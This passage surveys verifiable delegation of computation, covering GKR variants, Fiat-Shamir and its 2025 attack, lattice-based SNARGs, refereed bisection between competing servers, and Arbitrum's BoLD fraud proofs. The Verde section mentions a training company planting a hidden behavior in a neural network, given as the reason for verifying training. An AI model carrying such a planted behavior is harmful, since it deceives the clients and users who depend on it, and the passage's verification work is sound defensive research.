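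The gradual attack is a greater problem in a non-interactive version of the protocol, because a prover working alone can try many messages in each round and keep the one that shrinks the error most.

### Approximate GKR

Bitan and colleagues left the extension to circuits open. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, a preprint, give an approximate version of GKR for circuits that add and multiply complex numbers. The guarantee has two thresholds, $\Delta_0 < \Delta$:

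- If the claimed output is within $\Delta_0$ of the exact output, the verifier always accepts an honest prover.
- If the error is greater than $\Delta$, the verifier rejects with high probability, whatever the prover does.

For errors between the two thresholds, the verifier may do either.

Das and colleagues set the thresholds by working backward from the input. The final check accepts only if the remaining error is at most $5\Delta_0$. For the step before that, they calculate how large an error must be to almost certainly stay above $5\Delta_0$ after the next challenge. They repeat this up to the output, where the resulting threshold must be at most $\Delta$, which determines how small $\Delta_0$ has to be.

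The protocol labels gates with complex roots of unity instead of bits. These are numbers, such as 1, $-1$ and $i$, that give 1 when raised to some positive whole power. They all lie on the circle of radius 1 around zero, and the verifier draws its challenges from the same circle. Powers of a number on this circle all have magnitude 1, and a polynomial that is large somewhere on the circle can be close to zero only on a few short arcs, so a verifier using a random challenge is unlikely to miss a large error.

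These labels also limit how much rounding errors grow. Fixing one variable at a point on the circle multiplies existing errors by at most $\sqrt 2$ with the labels 1 and $-1$, compared with up to 3 with the labels 0 and 1. Over 20 variables, these bounds compound to about 1,000 and 3.5 billion.

However, the usual way of combining two claims about a layer no longer works, because a random point on the line between them generally lies off the circle. For example, the line $1-2t$ through $1$ and $-1$ reaches $1-2i$ at $t=i$, which has absolute value about 2.24. Das and colleagues keep both points instead. After the prover states values $a$ and $b$ for $V_i(u)$ and $V_i(v)$, the verifier draws a random root of unity $\lambda$, and the next claim is that $V_i(u)+\lambda V_i(v)$ is close to $a+\lambda b$. Because the prover fixes $a$ and $b$ before seeing $\lambda$, it can't arrange for their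 errors to cancel.

Given sufficiently accurate gate values, the honest prover takes on the order of $S\log S$ complex operations to compute its messages. The main cost is precision, because the number of bits that separate $\Delta_0$ from $\Delta$ grows with the circuit's depth. With $L$ layers, soundness error $\varepsilon$ and gate values of moderate size, the bound is on the order of

$$L \log S \cdot \log\frac{L\log S}{\varepsilon}.$$

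For the circuit of 100 layers with $2^{20}$ gates each and $\varepsilon = 1/100$, this comes to about 48,000 bits, ignoring constant factors. The analysis shows that this much precision is enough, but a sharper analysis might show that less is sufficient. With the current bound, a deep circuit needs numbers hundreds of times longer than floating-point hardware handles directly.

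## Cryptographic arguments and the removal of interaction

The protocols described so far are sound even against provers with unlimited computing power, which restricts them to problems that some algorithm can solve with limited memory. Arguments do not have this restriction, because they allow a successful cheating strategy to exist as long as no real prover could compute it.

*Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies* (Kalai, 2018) defines what a good argument should achieve for a computation of $T$ steps. The communication is polynomial in $\log T$ and in a security parameter $\lambda$, which is roughly the length of the cryptographic keys. The honest prover's time is polynomial in $T$ and $\lambda$, and the verifier's time is $n$ times a power of $\log T$, plus a polynomial in $\lambda$ and $\log T$. Arguments can do this for every problem in P, and for every problem in NP if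 the prover has a witness, which is data that makes the claim easy to check. For example, a bank could prove that it holds a million account records that add up to a published total, without sending the records. Proofs this short for all of NP would have consequences that theorists consider very unlikely.

### Merkle trees

In many arguments, the prover first commits to a long string without sending it. The prover usually does this with a Merkle tree, which uses a hash function $H$ that turns data of any length into a short value, typically 32 bytes. The function must be collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash.

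To commit to eight values $v_0,\ldots,v_7$, the prover hashes each one and then keeps hashing pairs until one hash is left:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | $R = H(h_{0123}, h_{4567})$ |
| Two hashes | $h_{0123} = H(h_{01},h_{23})$, $h_{4567} = H(h_{45},h_{67})$ |
| Four hashes | $h_{01}, h_{23}, h_{45}, h_{67}$, where $h_{01} = H(h_0,h_1)$ and so on |
| Leaves | $h_0,\ldots,h_7$, where $h_i = H(v_i)$ |

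The prover sends only the root $R$. To open position 5 later, it sends $v_5$ with the three hashes $h_4$, $h_{67}$ and $h_{0123}$. The verifier computes $h_5$, then $h_{45}$, $h_{4567}$ and the root, and compares the result with $R$. An opening contains one hash per level, so the hashes take 96 bytes for eight values and 1,280 bytes for $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) values.

If the prover could open position 5 to two different values, both openings would lead to the same root. At some level, the two computations would feed different inputs into $H$ and get the same output, which is a collision. Collisions exist because $H$ has more possible inputs than outputs, and a prover with unlimited time could find one. Protocols that rely on Merkle trees are therefore arguments, not proofs.

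### Kilian's argument

Three bits can be enough to check a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP), but the whole proof is longer than the computation. In 1992 Joe Kilian used a Merkle tree to avoid sending it. His argument has four messages:

1. The verifier picks a hash function from a large family. The choice matters because, for any single fixed function, some program has a collision written into it.
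2. The prover writes out the PCP, builds a Merkle tree over it and sends the root.
3. The verifier sends random coins, which determine the positions it wants to read.
4. The prover opens those positions. The verifier checks the openings against the root and then runs the usual PCP test on the values.

Suppose the PCP has $2^{40}$ bits, about 137 gigabytes, and each three-bit test catches a false claim at least a third of the time. Seventy tests together miss a false claim less than one time in a trillion. They need 210 openings, totaling about 270 kilobytes.

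The soundness proof runs a cheating prover many times from the moment it sent the root, with new coins each time, and collects its openings. If the prover opens the same position to different values in two runs, those openings contain a collision. Otherwise the openings all come from one fixed string, and such a string almost always fails the test when the claim is false. Kilian's argument works for all of NP and assumes only collision resistance.

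### Micali's single message

In 1994 Silvio Micali removed the interaction by having the prover compute the root and hash it to obtain the coins that the verifier would have sent. The prover publishes the root and openings together, and anyone can recompute the hash and check the result at any time.

A prover working alone can discard any root that leads to unfavorable coins and try another. A prover that tries a billion roots per second would take about 35 minutes to find one that passes the seventy tests above. The error for a single attempt must therefore be far smaller than in the interactive version. Reaching an error of $2^{-128}$ takes 219 tests and about 840 kilobytes of openings.

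Micali's security proof uses the random oracle model, which treats the hash function as a truly random function that every party can query but nobody can inspect. Real hash functions have short public programs, so the proof does not strictly apply to them.

### The Fiat-Shamir transform

Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had proposed the same replacement in 1986, and it works for any public-coin protocol. If the prover's messages are $m_1, m_2, \ldots$, the challenge in round $i$ becomes

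$$r_i = H(\text{statement}, m_1, \ldots, m_i).$$

In the Fiat–Shamir transform, the prover computes every challenge itself, so the transform cannot work for a protocol whose verifier keeps its random coins hidden. The GKR protocol suits the transform because its verifier sends only random field elements. For a circuit of 100 layers with $2^{20}$ gates each, the prover then sends its 14,100 field elements in a single message.

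The field must be larger than in the interactive protocol. In such a circuit, a false line polynomial can agree with the correct one at 20 points, so in a field of about $2^{61}$ elements each attempt succeeds with probability about one in $10^{17}$. Machines trying a combined $10^{12}$ polynomials per second would succeed in about 32 hours. With challenges from a field of $2^{124}$ elements, they would need more than $10^{16}$ years.

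Each hash must cover the full statement and every earlier message. If a hash leaves out a message or part of the statement, the prover can learn the challenge before choosing the omitted part and cheat in the way the sum-check section described. In March 2026, the security company OtterSec reported this kind of error in six proof systems, including Jolt, Expander and Binius64 (*Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug*). *VRMaaS* (2026), a design for proving the scores that an AI reward model assigns, also hashes the request's identifier, the verifier's identifier and a commitment to the model's weights, so that a server cannot reuse the challenges for a different request.

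The transform also makes the prover's work harder to parallelize. *zkComposer* (2026) points out that in GKR-based proofs for neural networks, the prover cannot begin the proof for one layer until it has completed the proofs for all preceding layers, because the challenges depend on those earlier proofs.

### The 2025 attack on GKR-based arguments

Theorists had long known of protocols that were designed to be secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov found the same weakness in a type of argument used in practice. In these arguments, the prover commits to an input that the verifier doesn't see and then runs the GKR protocol with the Fiat-Shamir transform. For every hash function, the researchers construct a circuit for which the verifier accepts a false statement.

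The circuit contains a copy of the hash function and uses it to compute the first challenge from its own input. This challenge is the point at which the verifier will evaluate the extension of the claimed outputs. The circuit then produces outputs that differ from the claimed ones but whose extension has the same value at that point. Suppose the prover claims two outputs of 0 and the challenge will be 5. The circuit can output 5 and 4, whose extension $5-x$ is 0 at $x=5$. The claim that the GKR protocol checks next is then true, so the prover can follow the rest of the protocol honestly.

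The assumption that a good hash function can stand in for a random oracle fails here, even though the prover hashes everything it should and the interactive protocol is still sound. A circuit can contain any real hash function, but not a truly random function, which has no short description. For this reason, *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* limits its security claims to the interactive protocol.

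The practical risk depends on who chooses the circuit. A client that delegates its own program gives the server no chance to insert the hash function. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (Schneier on Security), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier calls the affected situations "highly contrived" and doubts that practical breaks will follow. However, some systems accept programs from anyone and convert them into equations to prove. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extends the attack to such systems, including variants of the well-known Spartan and Aurora. The attack works when the conversion is expressive enough and an attacker controls the program.

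Fenzi also proves that the argument can be repaired by deriving the first challenge from the equations instead of from the program that generates them. The repaired argument is as secure as the same argument for equations that no program generated, so any weakness in that argument remains. Another defense could be to use a hash function that is too complex for the permitted circuits to compute. This is difficult for systems that prove the execution of arbitrary programs, since a program can compute any hash function.

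### Hiding the coins with private information retrieval

Other constructions rely on precise cryptographic assumptions instead of the random oracle. Kalai and Raz, in *Probabilistically Checkable Arguments*, reduce any public-coin interactive proof to two messages using private information retrieval, which fetches one entry of a database without revealing which one.

For each round, the prover prepares a database of its replies to every possible sequence of coins. The verifier draws all its coins at the start and sends a single message containing one hidden request per round. The prover answers the requests without learning the coins, so its reply in one round cannot depend on coins from later rounds. The verifier can prepare its message in advance because the message doesn't depend on the input.

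The databases grow exponentially with the number of coin tosses a reply depends on. In the version of GKR with 20-bit gate labels and 61-bit challenges, a reply can depend on about 40 challenges, or 2,440 bits, which would require a database of $2^{2440}$ entries. Goldwasser and colleagues' version can use shorter labels over a larger alphabet, so each reply depends on only $O(\log n)$ bits and the databases have polynomial size. This combination gives the one-round arguments in their 2008 work.

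The security parameter must be at least the number of bits that the original proof exchanges, so the verifier's time grows with the circuit's depth. Only the verifier can check the reply, because checking it requires a secret key. The verifier can use each key only once, since a prover that sees whether a specially prepared reply is accepted can learn something about the key.

### No-signaling proofs

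To cover all of P, theorists started from proofs with several provers who cannot communicate with one another. These are much more powerful than proofs with one prover, because the verifier can check the provers' answers against one another. A client with one server can try to simulate the provers by encrypting each prover's question under a different key, using fully homomorphic encryption. This lets the server compute on encrypted data, so it can work out each answer without seeing any question.

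The encryption ensures that no answer reveals anything about the other questions, but the answers can still depend on each other. Suppose two provers receive random bits $a$ and $b$ and win if their answers $x$ and $y$ differ exactly when $a$ and $b$ are both 1. Provers who cannot communicate win at most three quarters of the time, for example by always answering 0. A joint strategy using both questions can always win by choosing $x$ at random and then choosing the $y$ that wins. Each answer on its own is still a fair coin toss, so it reveals nothing about the other prover's question. Physicists call such strategies no-signaling. In 2016 Yevgeniy Dodis and three co-authors built a proof and an encryption scheme that would let a server cheat with such a strategy.

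In *How to Delegate Computations*, Kalai, Raz and Rothblum (2013) solved this by constructing multi-prover proofs that are sound even against no-signaling strategies. The number of simulated provers grows as a power of $\log T$. Two provers would not be enough, because two-prover proofs of this kind cover only PSPACE even with a polynomial-time verifier. This gave the first one-round argument for every problem in P based on a standard type of assumption. It does not extend to all of NP, because an algorithm can find the best no-signaling strategy by solving a system of linear inequalities. As with Kalai and Raz's method, only the client that holds the secret keys can check the answer.

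### Public verification from lattice assumptions

Learning with errors (LWE) is the problem of finding a secret list of numbers from linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small random errors. A computer could solve the equations by elimination if there were no errors, but the errors appear to make the problem hard even for quantum computers. Its difficulty is related to that of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

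In *SNARGs for Bounded Depth Computations and PPAD Hardness from Sub-Exponential LWE*, Jawale, Kalai and colleagues use learning with errors (LWE) to build hash functions that make the Fiat-Shamir transform provably sound for sum-check and GKR. With these functions, it is infeasible to find a false polynomial that hashes to one of the few points where it agrees with the correct one. In *Fiat-Shamir From Simpler Assumptions* (2018), Canetti, Chen and colleagues had done this for the shallow circuits of NC, but they had to assume encryption with almost optimal security.

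This does not contradict the 2025 attack, because Jawale and colleagues fix the circuit in advance and give the verifier the circuit's whole input. In the attack, the prover chooses a circuit to suit the hash function and supplies a hidden input.

In 2021 Arka Rai Choudhuri, Abhishek Jain and Zhengzhong Jin extended public verification to all of P under LWE. The prover commits to the state of the computation after every step and gives a short argument that each state follows from the previous one, which is a cryptographic form of batch verification. The commitment has a hidden position at which the committed value is unique, and the prover cannot tell where it is. The security proof starts from the known initial state and moves this position along the computation one step at a time, showing that an incorrect state cannot appear anywhere. *Unambiguous SNARGs for P from LWE with Applications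 to PPAD Hardness* (Chen, Freitag and colleagues, 2025) constructs unambiguous arguments for P, also from LWE, in which a prover cannot feasibly find a second accepting proof of a true statement.

| Construction | Covers | Assumption | Verifier's time | Who can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Raz, with GKR | shallow circuits | exponentially hard private information retrieval | polynomial in $n$ and $\lambda$ | holder of a single-use secret key |
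| Kalai and colleagues | P | sub-exponentially hard private information retrieval | $n$ times a power of $\log T$ | holder of the secret keys |
| Jawale and colleagues | log-space uniform circuits | sub-exponentially hard LWE | $D+n$ times a power of $\log S$ | anyone |
| Choudhuri, Jain and Jin | P | LWE | a power of $\log T$, after reading the input | anyone |

The times in the last three rows omit factors that depend on $\lambda$. *SNARGs for P from Sub-exponential DDH and QR* (Hulett, Jawale and colleagues, 2022) achieves public verification for all deterministic computations without lattices. It uses two older number-theoretic assumptions, although a large quantum computer would break both.

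One-message arguments for all of NP still need stronger assumptions than Kilian's interactive argument. Hsieh, Jain and colleagues (2026) write in *SNARGs for NP from Unprovability of Mathematical Theorems* that the known constructions rely on random oracles, on assumptions about how an attacker must compute its messages, or on tools such as program obfuscation, which hides how a program works. Their alternative combines LWE and other standard assumptions with the assumption that a certain weak system of arithmetic cannot prove the correctness of any efficient method for certifying that particular logical truths have no short proofs. If that assumption is false, there would be a surprisingly simple solution to a problem in logic that decades of work have not solved.

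## Delegation to two competing servers

A client that can hire a second server can avoid most of this cryptography by using refereed delegation. The client gives both servers the same task and accepts the answer if they agree. If they disagree, each server tries to show a referee, usually the client, that the other is wrong. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, showed that the client gets the correct answer if at least one server is honest, even though it doesn't know which one.

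Refereed delegation with five servers works even if four are dishonest, whereas a majority vote fails if three return the same false answer. With two servers, a referee that rejects one server's answer can use the other's, while a verifier that rejects the claim in a single-prover protocol is left without an answer.

### Refereed games

The idea comes from refereed games, which Uriel Feige, Adi Shamir and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in complexity theory. In these games, a polynomial-time verifier exchanges messages with two provers of unlimited computational power, one arguing that the answer is yes and the other that it is no.

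A second prover makes problems in PSPACE easy to verify. To decide whether a quantified formula is true, the prover who says it is true chooses a value for each "there exists" variable, and the opponent chooses a value for each "for all" variable. They choose in the order of the quantifiers, then the verifier evaluates the formula once. For "for all $x_1$ there exists $x_2$ different from $x_1$", the opponent names a bit and the first prover answers with the other bit. The verifier doesn't need polynomials or randomness. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) credits Chandra and Stockmeyer with showing that such games, with every move public, can decide every problem in PSPACE.

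Private messages can make the games more powerful. In 1997 Feige and Kilian showed that when the verifier questions each prover separately, games with one round decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. With polynomially many rounds, they decide exactly the problems in EXP, the class of problems solvable in time $2^{p(n)}$ for some polynomial $p$. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* explains that the proof that these games can decide every problem in EXP uses arithmetization. The proof that they can decide no others comes from earlier work by Koller and Megiddo on algorithms for two-player games. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (Gutoski, 2010) lists the power of games with any constant number of turns above two as an open question, where one round counts as two turns.

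According to *Class Description*, an online catalogue of complexity classes, even polynomially many rounds cover only PSPACE if the verifier's coins are public. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Approximation Algorithms for PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) showed that a verifier can decide any PSPACE problem by tossing on the order of $\log n$ coins and reading a constant number of bits of a public debate.

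Memory use limits which computations a polynomial-time verifier can check with a single prover, but running time is the limit when the verifier exchanges private messages with two competing provers. This difference matters for the deep, memory-intensive computations that single-prover proofs don't yet cover.

### The bisection protocol

If two servers start a deterministic program in the same state and end in different states, at some step they go from the same state to different ones. The referee can find such a step by bisection and execute only that step.

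For example, suppose a program starts with 2 and, eight times in a row, squares the current number, adds 5 and takes the remainder after division by 97. Server A runs it correctly. Server B writes 24 instead of 23 at step 6 and continues from there:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server A | 2 | 9 | 86 | 29 | 70 | 55 | 23 | 49 | 78 |
| Server B | 2 | 9 | 86 | 29 | 70 | 55 | 24 | 96 | 6 |

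The referee sees only the outputs, 78 and 6. It asks both servers for the value after step 4, and both return 70. It then asks about step 6, where they disagree, and step 5, where both return 55. The referee computes $55^2+5 = 3{,}030$, which leaves remainder 23, so B's value for step 6 is wrong.

Server B could have claimed 23 at step 6 instead. The referee would then have asked about step 7. If B had answered 49, it would have had to defend the false claim that 49 leads to 6, and any other answer would itself have been false. B can influence which step the referee examines, but it will have to make a false claim about that step.

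A real program's state may fill gigabytes of memory, so the servers send hashes instead. Each server keeps its memory in a Merkle tree and hashes the root together with the processor's registers, which gives 32 bytes for the entire state. For a program of $T$ steps, the protocol works as follows:

1. The referee computes the hash of the starting state from the program and the input. Each server sends the hash of its final state, which includes the output.
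2. The referee asks both servers for the hash of the state halfway through the disputed interval. If the two hashes match, the second half becomes the new disputed interval. Otherwise, the first half does.
3. They repeat this until the interval is a single step, which takes about $\log_2 T$ rounds.
4. The servers open the registers and the few memory cells that the step reads or writes. The referee checks these values against the hash that both servers gave for the state before the step.
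5. The referee executes the step and computes the hash of the resulting state. It rejects any server whose claimed hash is different.

When a step changes one cell, the referee can recompute the root using the hashes in that cell's opening, without seeing the rest of the memory.

### Why the honest server wins

Suppose server A is honest and server B claims a different output. Throughout the search, the servers agree on the hash at the start of the disputed interval and disagree on the hash at its end. This is true at first because both servers must start from the state the referee computed, and their final hashes differ. The halving rule keeps it true in every round.

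When the interval has shrunk to the step from time $t$ to $t+1$, the hash both servers gave for time $t$ is the hash of the true state, because A sent it. A can therefore open the correct registers and cells, and the referee obtains the true hash for time $t+1$. This hash matches A's claim but not B's, so the referee rejects B. The referee applies the same rule to both servers, so it does not need to know in advance which one is honest.

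If B answers, it can interfere only by opening a false value against the agreed hash. This requires a hash collision, so the protocol is an argument. Unlike in sum-check, a false claim cannot pass because of a lucky challenge, since the referee makes no random choices after picking the hash function. B could also refuse to answer, so in practice the referee sets deadlines.

The proof requires the program to be deterministic. If the program uses random numbers, the client must supply them or a seed that generates them, because otherwise two honest servers could reach different states.

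### A run of a trillion steps

For a program of $2^{40}$ steps, about 1.1 trillion, repeated halving takes 40 rounds. Each server sends one 32-byte hash per round, or 1,280 bytes in total.

The servers can reduce the number of rounds by dividing the interval into more pieces. If they send the hashes at 1,023 equally spaced points, the referee looks for the first piece whose endpoint they dispute, and the interval shrinks by a factor of 1,024:

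| | Halving | 1,024 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 40 | 4 |
| Sent by each server per round | 32 bytes | about 33 kB |
| Sent by each server in total | 1,280 bytes | about 131 kB |

For a memory of $2^{30}$ cells, the referee needs about one kilobyte of hashes for each cell opened in the last step. Over the whole dispute, it hashes the input once, compares at most a few thousand hashes, and executes one step. Its work hardly depends on the running time or memory size, and not at all on the circuit's depth.

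A server that saved no intermediate states during its original run has to recompute them. With halving, it reruns half the program, then a quarter, and so on, which adds up to just under one full run. With 1,024 pieces and snapshots saved at the first 1,023 points, it reruns only $2^{30}$, $2^{20}$ and $2^{10}$ steps for the later rounds, about 0.1% of the program. At a billion steps per second, the original run takes 18 minutes and the reruns take about a second, not counting hashing. But 1,023 snapshots of a one-gigabyte memory take up about a terabyte, unless the server stores only the changes. If the servers agree, neither has to rerun anything, and the main overhead is that two servers did the same work.

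The method covers every polynomial-time program. That includes the earlier example of a billion chained scramblings with a million words in memory, which is too deep for the GKR protocol and uses too much memory for the small-memory protocols. Bisection narrows a dispute to a single step in 30 rounds. The referee then settles it by opening the two words that the step reads and performing one scrambling.

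Canetti and colleagues first described the protocol for Turing machines, then adapted it to x86 processors. Their prototype, Quin, works on Windows programs. They tested it on live cloud services with several parameter settings and concluded that it was practical and efficient for the client and the servers.

### Fewer rounds and no hashing

A protocol with competing servers can also use the algebra of the GKR protocol instead of a hash function. In *Two protocols for delegation of computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2012) gave a one-round protocol for log-space uniform circuits that is sound even if the dishonest server has unlimited computing power. At the time, all known one-round protocols with short messages for a single server were arguments.

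*Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014) gives a similar one-round protocol, found independently, and extends it to any number of rounds $r$. It combines the GKR protocol with Feige and Kilian's one-round games. For a circuit of size $S$ and depth $D$, the communication is $D^{1/r}$ times a power of $\log S$. If the circuit is log-space uniform, the verifier's time has the same bound, plus the nearly linear time needed to evaluate the input's low-degree extension at one point.

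For a circuit with $2^{30}$ layers, the factor $D^{1/r}$ is about a billion with one round, 32,768 with two, 1,024 with three and 32 with six. With on the order of $\log D/\log\log S$ rounds, the communication is polylogarithmic in $S$ for any depth. Log-space uniform circuits cover all of P, so two competing provers can prove any polynomial-time computation to a verifier that runs in nearly linear time, without cryptographic assumptions. No one has shown that a single prover can do the same.

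| Protocol | Most useful for | Rounds | Needs, besides one honest server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | any polynomial-time program | about $\log_2 T$, or fewer with longer messages | a collision-resistant hash function |
| One-round protocols | shallow log-space uniform circuits | 1 | private channels |
| Kol and Raz with more rounds | log-space uniform circuits of any depth | up to about $\log D/\log\log S$ | private channels |

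The protocols without hashing require that the provers not communicate with each other, and their verifier sends private questions. In the bisection protocol, every message is public, so outsiders can check the referee's decision. Its servers also work with the program's steps, while the algebraic protocols first turn the program into a circuit over a finite field.

### Disputes about training a neural network

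*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to training and running neural networks. A client that pays a company to train a model can't easily tell whether the company stopped early or planted a hidden behavior in the model. Verde lets the client hire two or more companies and settle any disagreement between them with a small computation.

Ordinary bisection is awkward here because the state is large, including all the model's parameters and the optimizer's records, which guide later updates. On one computer, hashing this state took about 2.5 seconds for a model with one billion parameters and 15 seconds for one with eight billion. The servers therefore save and hash the state only at chosen training steps, then rerun the disputed stretch with more frequent checkpoints. With 20 checkpoints per level, the reruns amount to less than 6% of the training, and storing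 the larger model's parameters takes a few hundred gigabytes. With 100 checkpoints, the servers rerun less than 1.1% but need a few terabytes.

This search identifies the first training step on which the servers disagree. The referee still cannot easily repeat that step, which may need more memory than the model itself. The servers therefore break the step down into its operators, such as matrix multiplications. Each server makes a record for every operator, listing its type, where its inputs come from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first record that differs between the servers, and there are three possibilities:

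- The records differ in the operator or its connections. The referee compares them with the client's description of the model.
- They differ in the hash of an input. If the input comes from the previous checkpoint, the referee asks for a Merkle opening. If it comes from an earlier operator, both servers already agreed on that operator's output.
- They agree on everything except an output. Only in this case does the referee have to do the arithmetic.

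Each checkpoint hash is the root of a Merkle tree over the operator records from the latest training step. A server therefore can't use one set of records to find the disputed step and another to argue about the operators.

Arun and colleagues estimate that checking one operator takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The referee can reduce this further by splitting the operator into smaller ones. If two servers disagree about a matrix product, for example, the referee only needs to recompute one entry on which they differ.

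### Getting the same bits on different hardware

Two honest servers with different graphics processors usually don't produce identical results, because the processors divide long floating-point sums among their cores differently and so add the terms in different orders. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, but adding 1 and 1 first and then adding their sum gives 16,777,218.

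Even a difference in the last bit changes the hash completely. The search would then lead to an operator that both servers had computed acceptably, and the referee would reject whichever server's rounding differed from the referee's.

Arun and colleagues solve this with RepOps, a library of operators that always add in the same order. For a matrix product, it computes different entries in parallel but adds up the terms of each entry one after another. This leaves some of the processor's capacity unused. For large matrices, it added about 35% to the running time on one processor and 60% to 70% on another. For complete models, the extra running time compared with standard software was:

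| Model | Processor | Running the model | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

Two servers that train the one-billion-parameter model on A100 processors together use about 3.3 times the computing time of one ordinary run. The worst case in the table is about 9.5 times. Arun and colleagues say a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. They cite a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a network with 125 million parameters.

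These measurements cover the reproducible operators, while the percentages for rerunning disputed steps are calculations. The tests also used 32-bit arithmetic on one processor per server. Large models usually train on many processors, often with 16-bit numbers, and fewer processors follow a common rounding standard for 16-bit arithmetic. To support training on many processors, RepOps would also have to fix the order in which they combine their results, which Arun and colleagues leave to future work.

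An alternative by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh computes in higher precision, rounds the results and records the rounding decisions that could go either way. It takes only 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as ordinary training for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but it produces 18 megabytes of records per training step. It also fails if hardware differences exceed the extra precision.

### When both servers are wrong

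If both servers return the same false answer, the client accepts it without a dispute. If they return different false answers, the referee rejects at least one of them but may accept the other. Winning a dispute shows only that the opponent made a false claim about one step, so the winner's own run may contain errors elsewhere.

Hiring more servers makes it less likely that all of them are dishonest, provided they fail independently. If each server has a one-in-ten chance of being dishonest, the chance that all are dishonest is one in a hundred with two servers and one in a million with six. When servers disagree, the client can settle the disputes in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and an honest server wins every dispute it enters.

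This calculation does not hold when the servers share a cause of failure. If they all rent machines from the same data center and an attacker controls it one time in a thousand, the client's risk stays at about one in a thousand however many servers it hires. A bug in software that they all use has the same effect. Arun and colleagues therefore say that refereed delegation needs a large pool of providers that are unlikely to collude or to suffer related faults. A single-prover proof does not need such a pool, because its soundness holds even if the only server is dishonest.

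Deliberate collusion is somewhat fragile because every server must take part. Any one of them can report the true answer and be certain of winning the dispute. A client can encourage this by requiring each server to put down a deposit, which the server loses if another proves it wrong.

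## Dispute resolution in blockchain rollups

Optimistic rollups apply refereed delegation in a setting where strangers run the servers and a wrong answer could release billions of dollars. A blockchain such as Ethereum is a public ledger maintained by thousands of computers. Each one repeats every transaction, which makes computation on the blockchain slow and expensive. A rollup runs its transactions on separate machines. It publishes a hash of the resulting state on Ethereum, along with the transaction data so that anyone can rerun the transactions.

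Ethereum doesn't check this hash when it arrives. Whoever posts it puts down a bond, a deposit they lose if the result proves false. Anyone who gets a different result can challenge it within a fixed window, usually about a week. The two sides then settle the dispute by bisection, and a smart contract, a program that Ethereum runs, enforces the rules. Developers call this procedure a fraud proof or fault proof. If nobody objects before the window closes, the result stands, which is why these rollups are called optimistic.

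A user who moves money to the rollup locks it in a contract on Ethereum, and that contract pays out according to the latest confirmed state. An attacker who got a false state confirmed could therefore withdraw other people's money.

### One dispute on Arbitrum, from posting to payout

Arbitrum One, a rollup built by Offchain Labs, settles disputes with a protocol called BoLD (Bounded Liquidity Delay). The procedure below follows Arbitrum's technical documentation for BoLD. Suppose Bob posts a false result and Alice has the correct one.

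Bob's post, called an assertion, gives the hash of the rollup's latest block and the root of a Merkle tree over the hashes of all blocks since the previous assertion. He has to put down a bond of 3,600 ETH, Ethereum's currency, which an honest participant can carry over from one assertion to the next. If nobody challenges an assertion, anyone can have it confirmed after 6.4 days.

Alice reruns the transactions, gets a different hash and posts her own assertion with another 3,600 ETH. A single block can take up to $2^{42}$ instructions, whose 32-byte hashes would fill about 140 terabytes, so the search goes through three levels, each with its own smaller trees:

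| Level | Unit | Most units | Halvings | Bond for each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one block | $2^{26}$ | 26 | 3,600 ETH, already posted |
| 2 | $2^{23}$ instructions | $2^{19}$ | 19 | 555 ETH |
| 3 | one instruction | $2^{23}$ | 23 | 79 ETH |

After at most 68 halvings, Alice and Bob have narrowed their disagreement to one WebAssembly (WASM) instruction. WASM is a compact instruction set designed for web browsers, and the developers compile the rollup's program into it. Alice submits the parts of the machine's state that the instruction uses, the contract executes the instruction, and the result matches her claim.

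Alice's assertion still has to accumulate 6.4 days on its timer before it wins. Every claim in the dispute has a timer that runs while no rival contests it. A claim that has been split into two halves also inherits the lower of the halves' totals. The time Bob spends not answering counts in Alice's favor, so he can't stall forever. *Arbitrum One*, a page by the rollup assessment group L2BEAT, puts the longest possible dispute at 12 days and 17 hours, if both sides are as slow as the rules allow.

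Alice is due back all 4,234 ETH she put up, while Bob loses the same amount. Most of Bob's money goes to the treasury of the Arbitrum DAO, the body of token holders that governs the rollup. Bankless' *Arbitrum's BoLD Journey Forward* reports that winning challengers get 1% of a false proposer's funds, which would be 36 ETH of Bob's first bond. A larger share would let an attacker challenge its own false assertion, delay everyone's withdrawals and recover most of its deposit. Refunds are complicated because, as Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing challenge bonds in Arbitrum BoLD* explains, the contracts can't determine which of the smaller bonds backed honest claims, even after confirming the correct assertion.

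### What changes when anyone can take part

The basic bisection protocol has a fixed list of servers, but challengers on a public blockchain are anonymous, so one attacker can pose as hundreds of them, including allies of the honest side. If the referee asked for a midpoint hash and took the first reply from the honest side, an attacker could join that side and deliberately give a wrong one. BoLD prevents this because the honest side's Merkle root already fixes every intermediate hash. Anyone moving for that side must supply the hash that matches the root, so a saboteur can only make the same move an honest party would have made.

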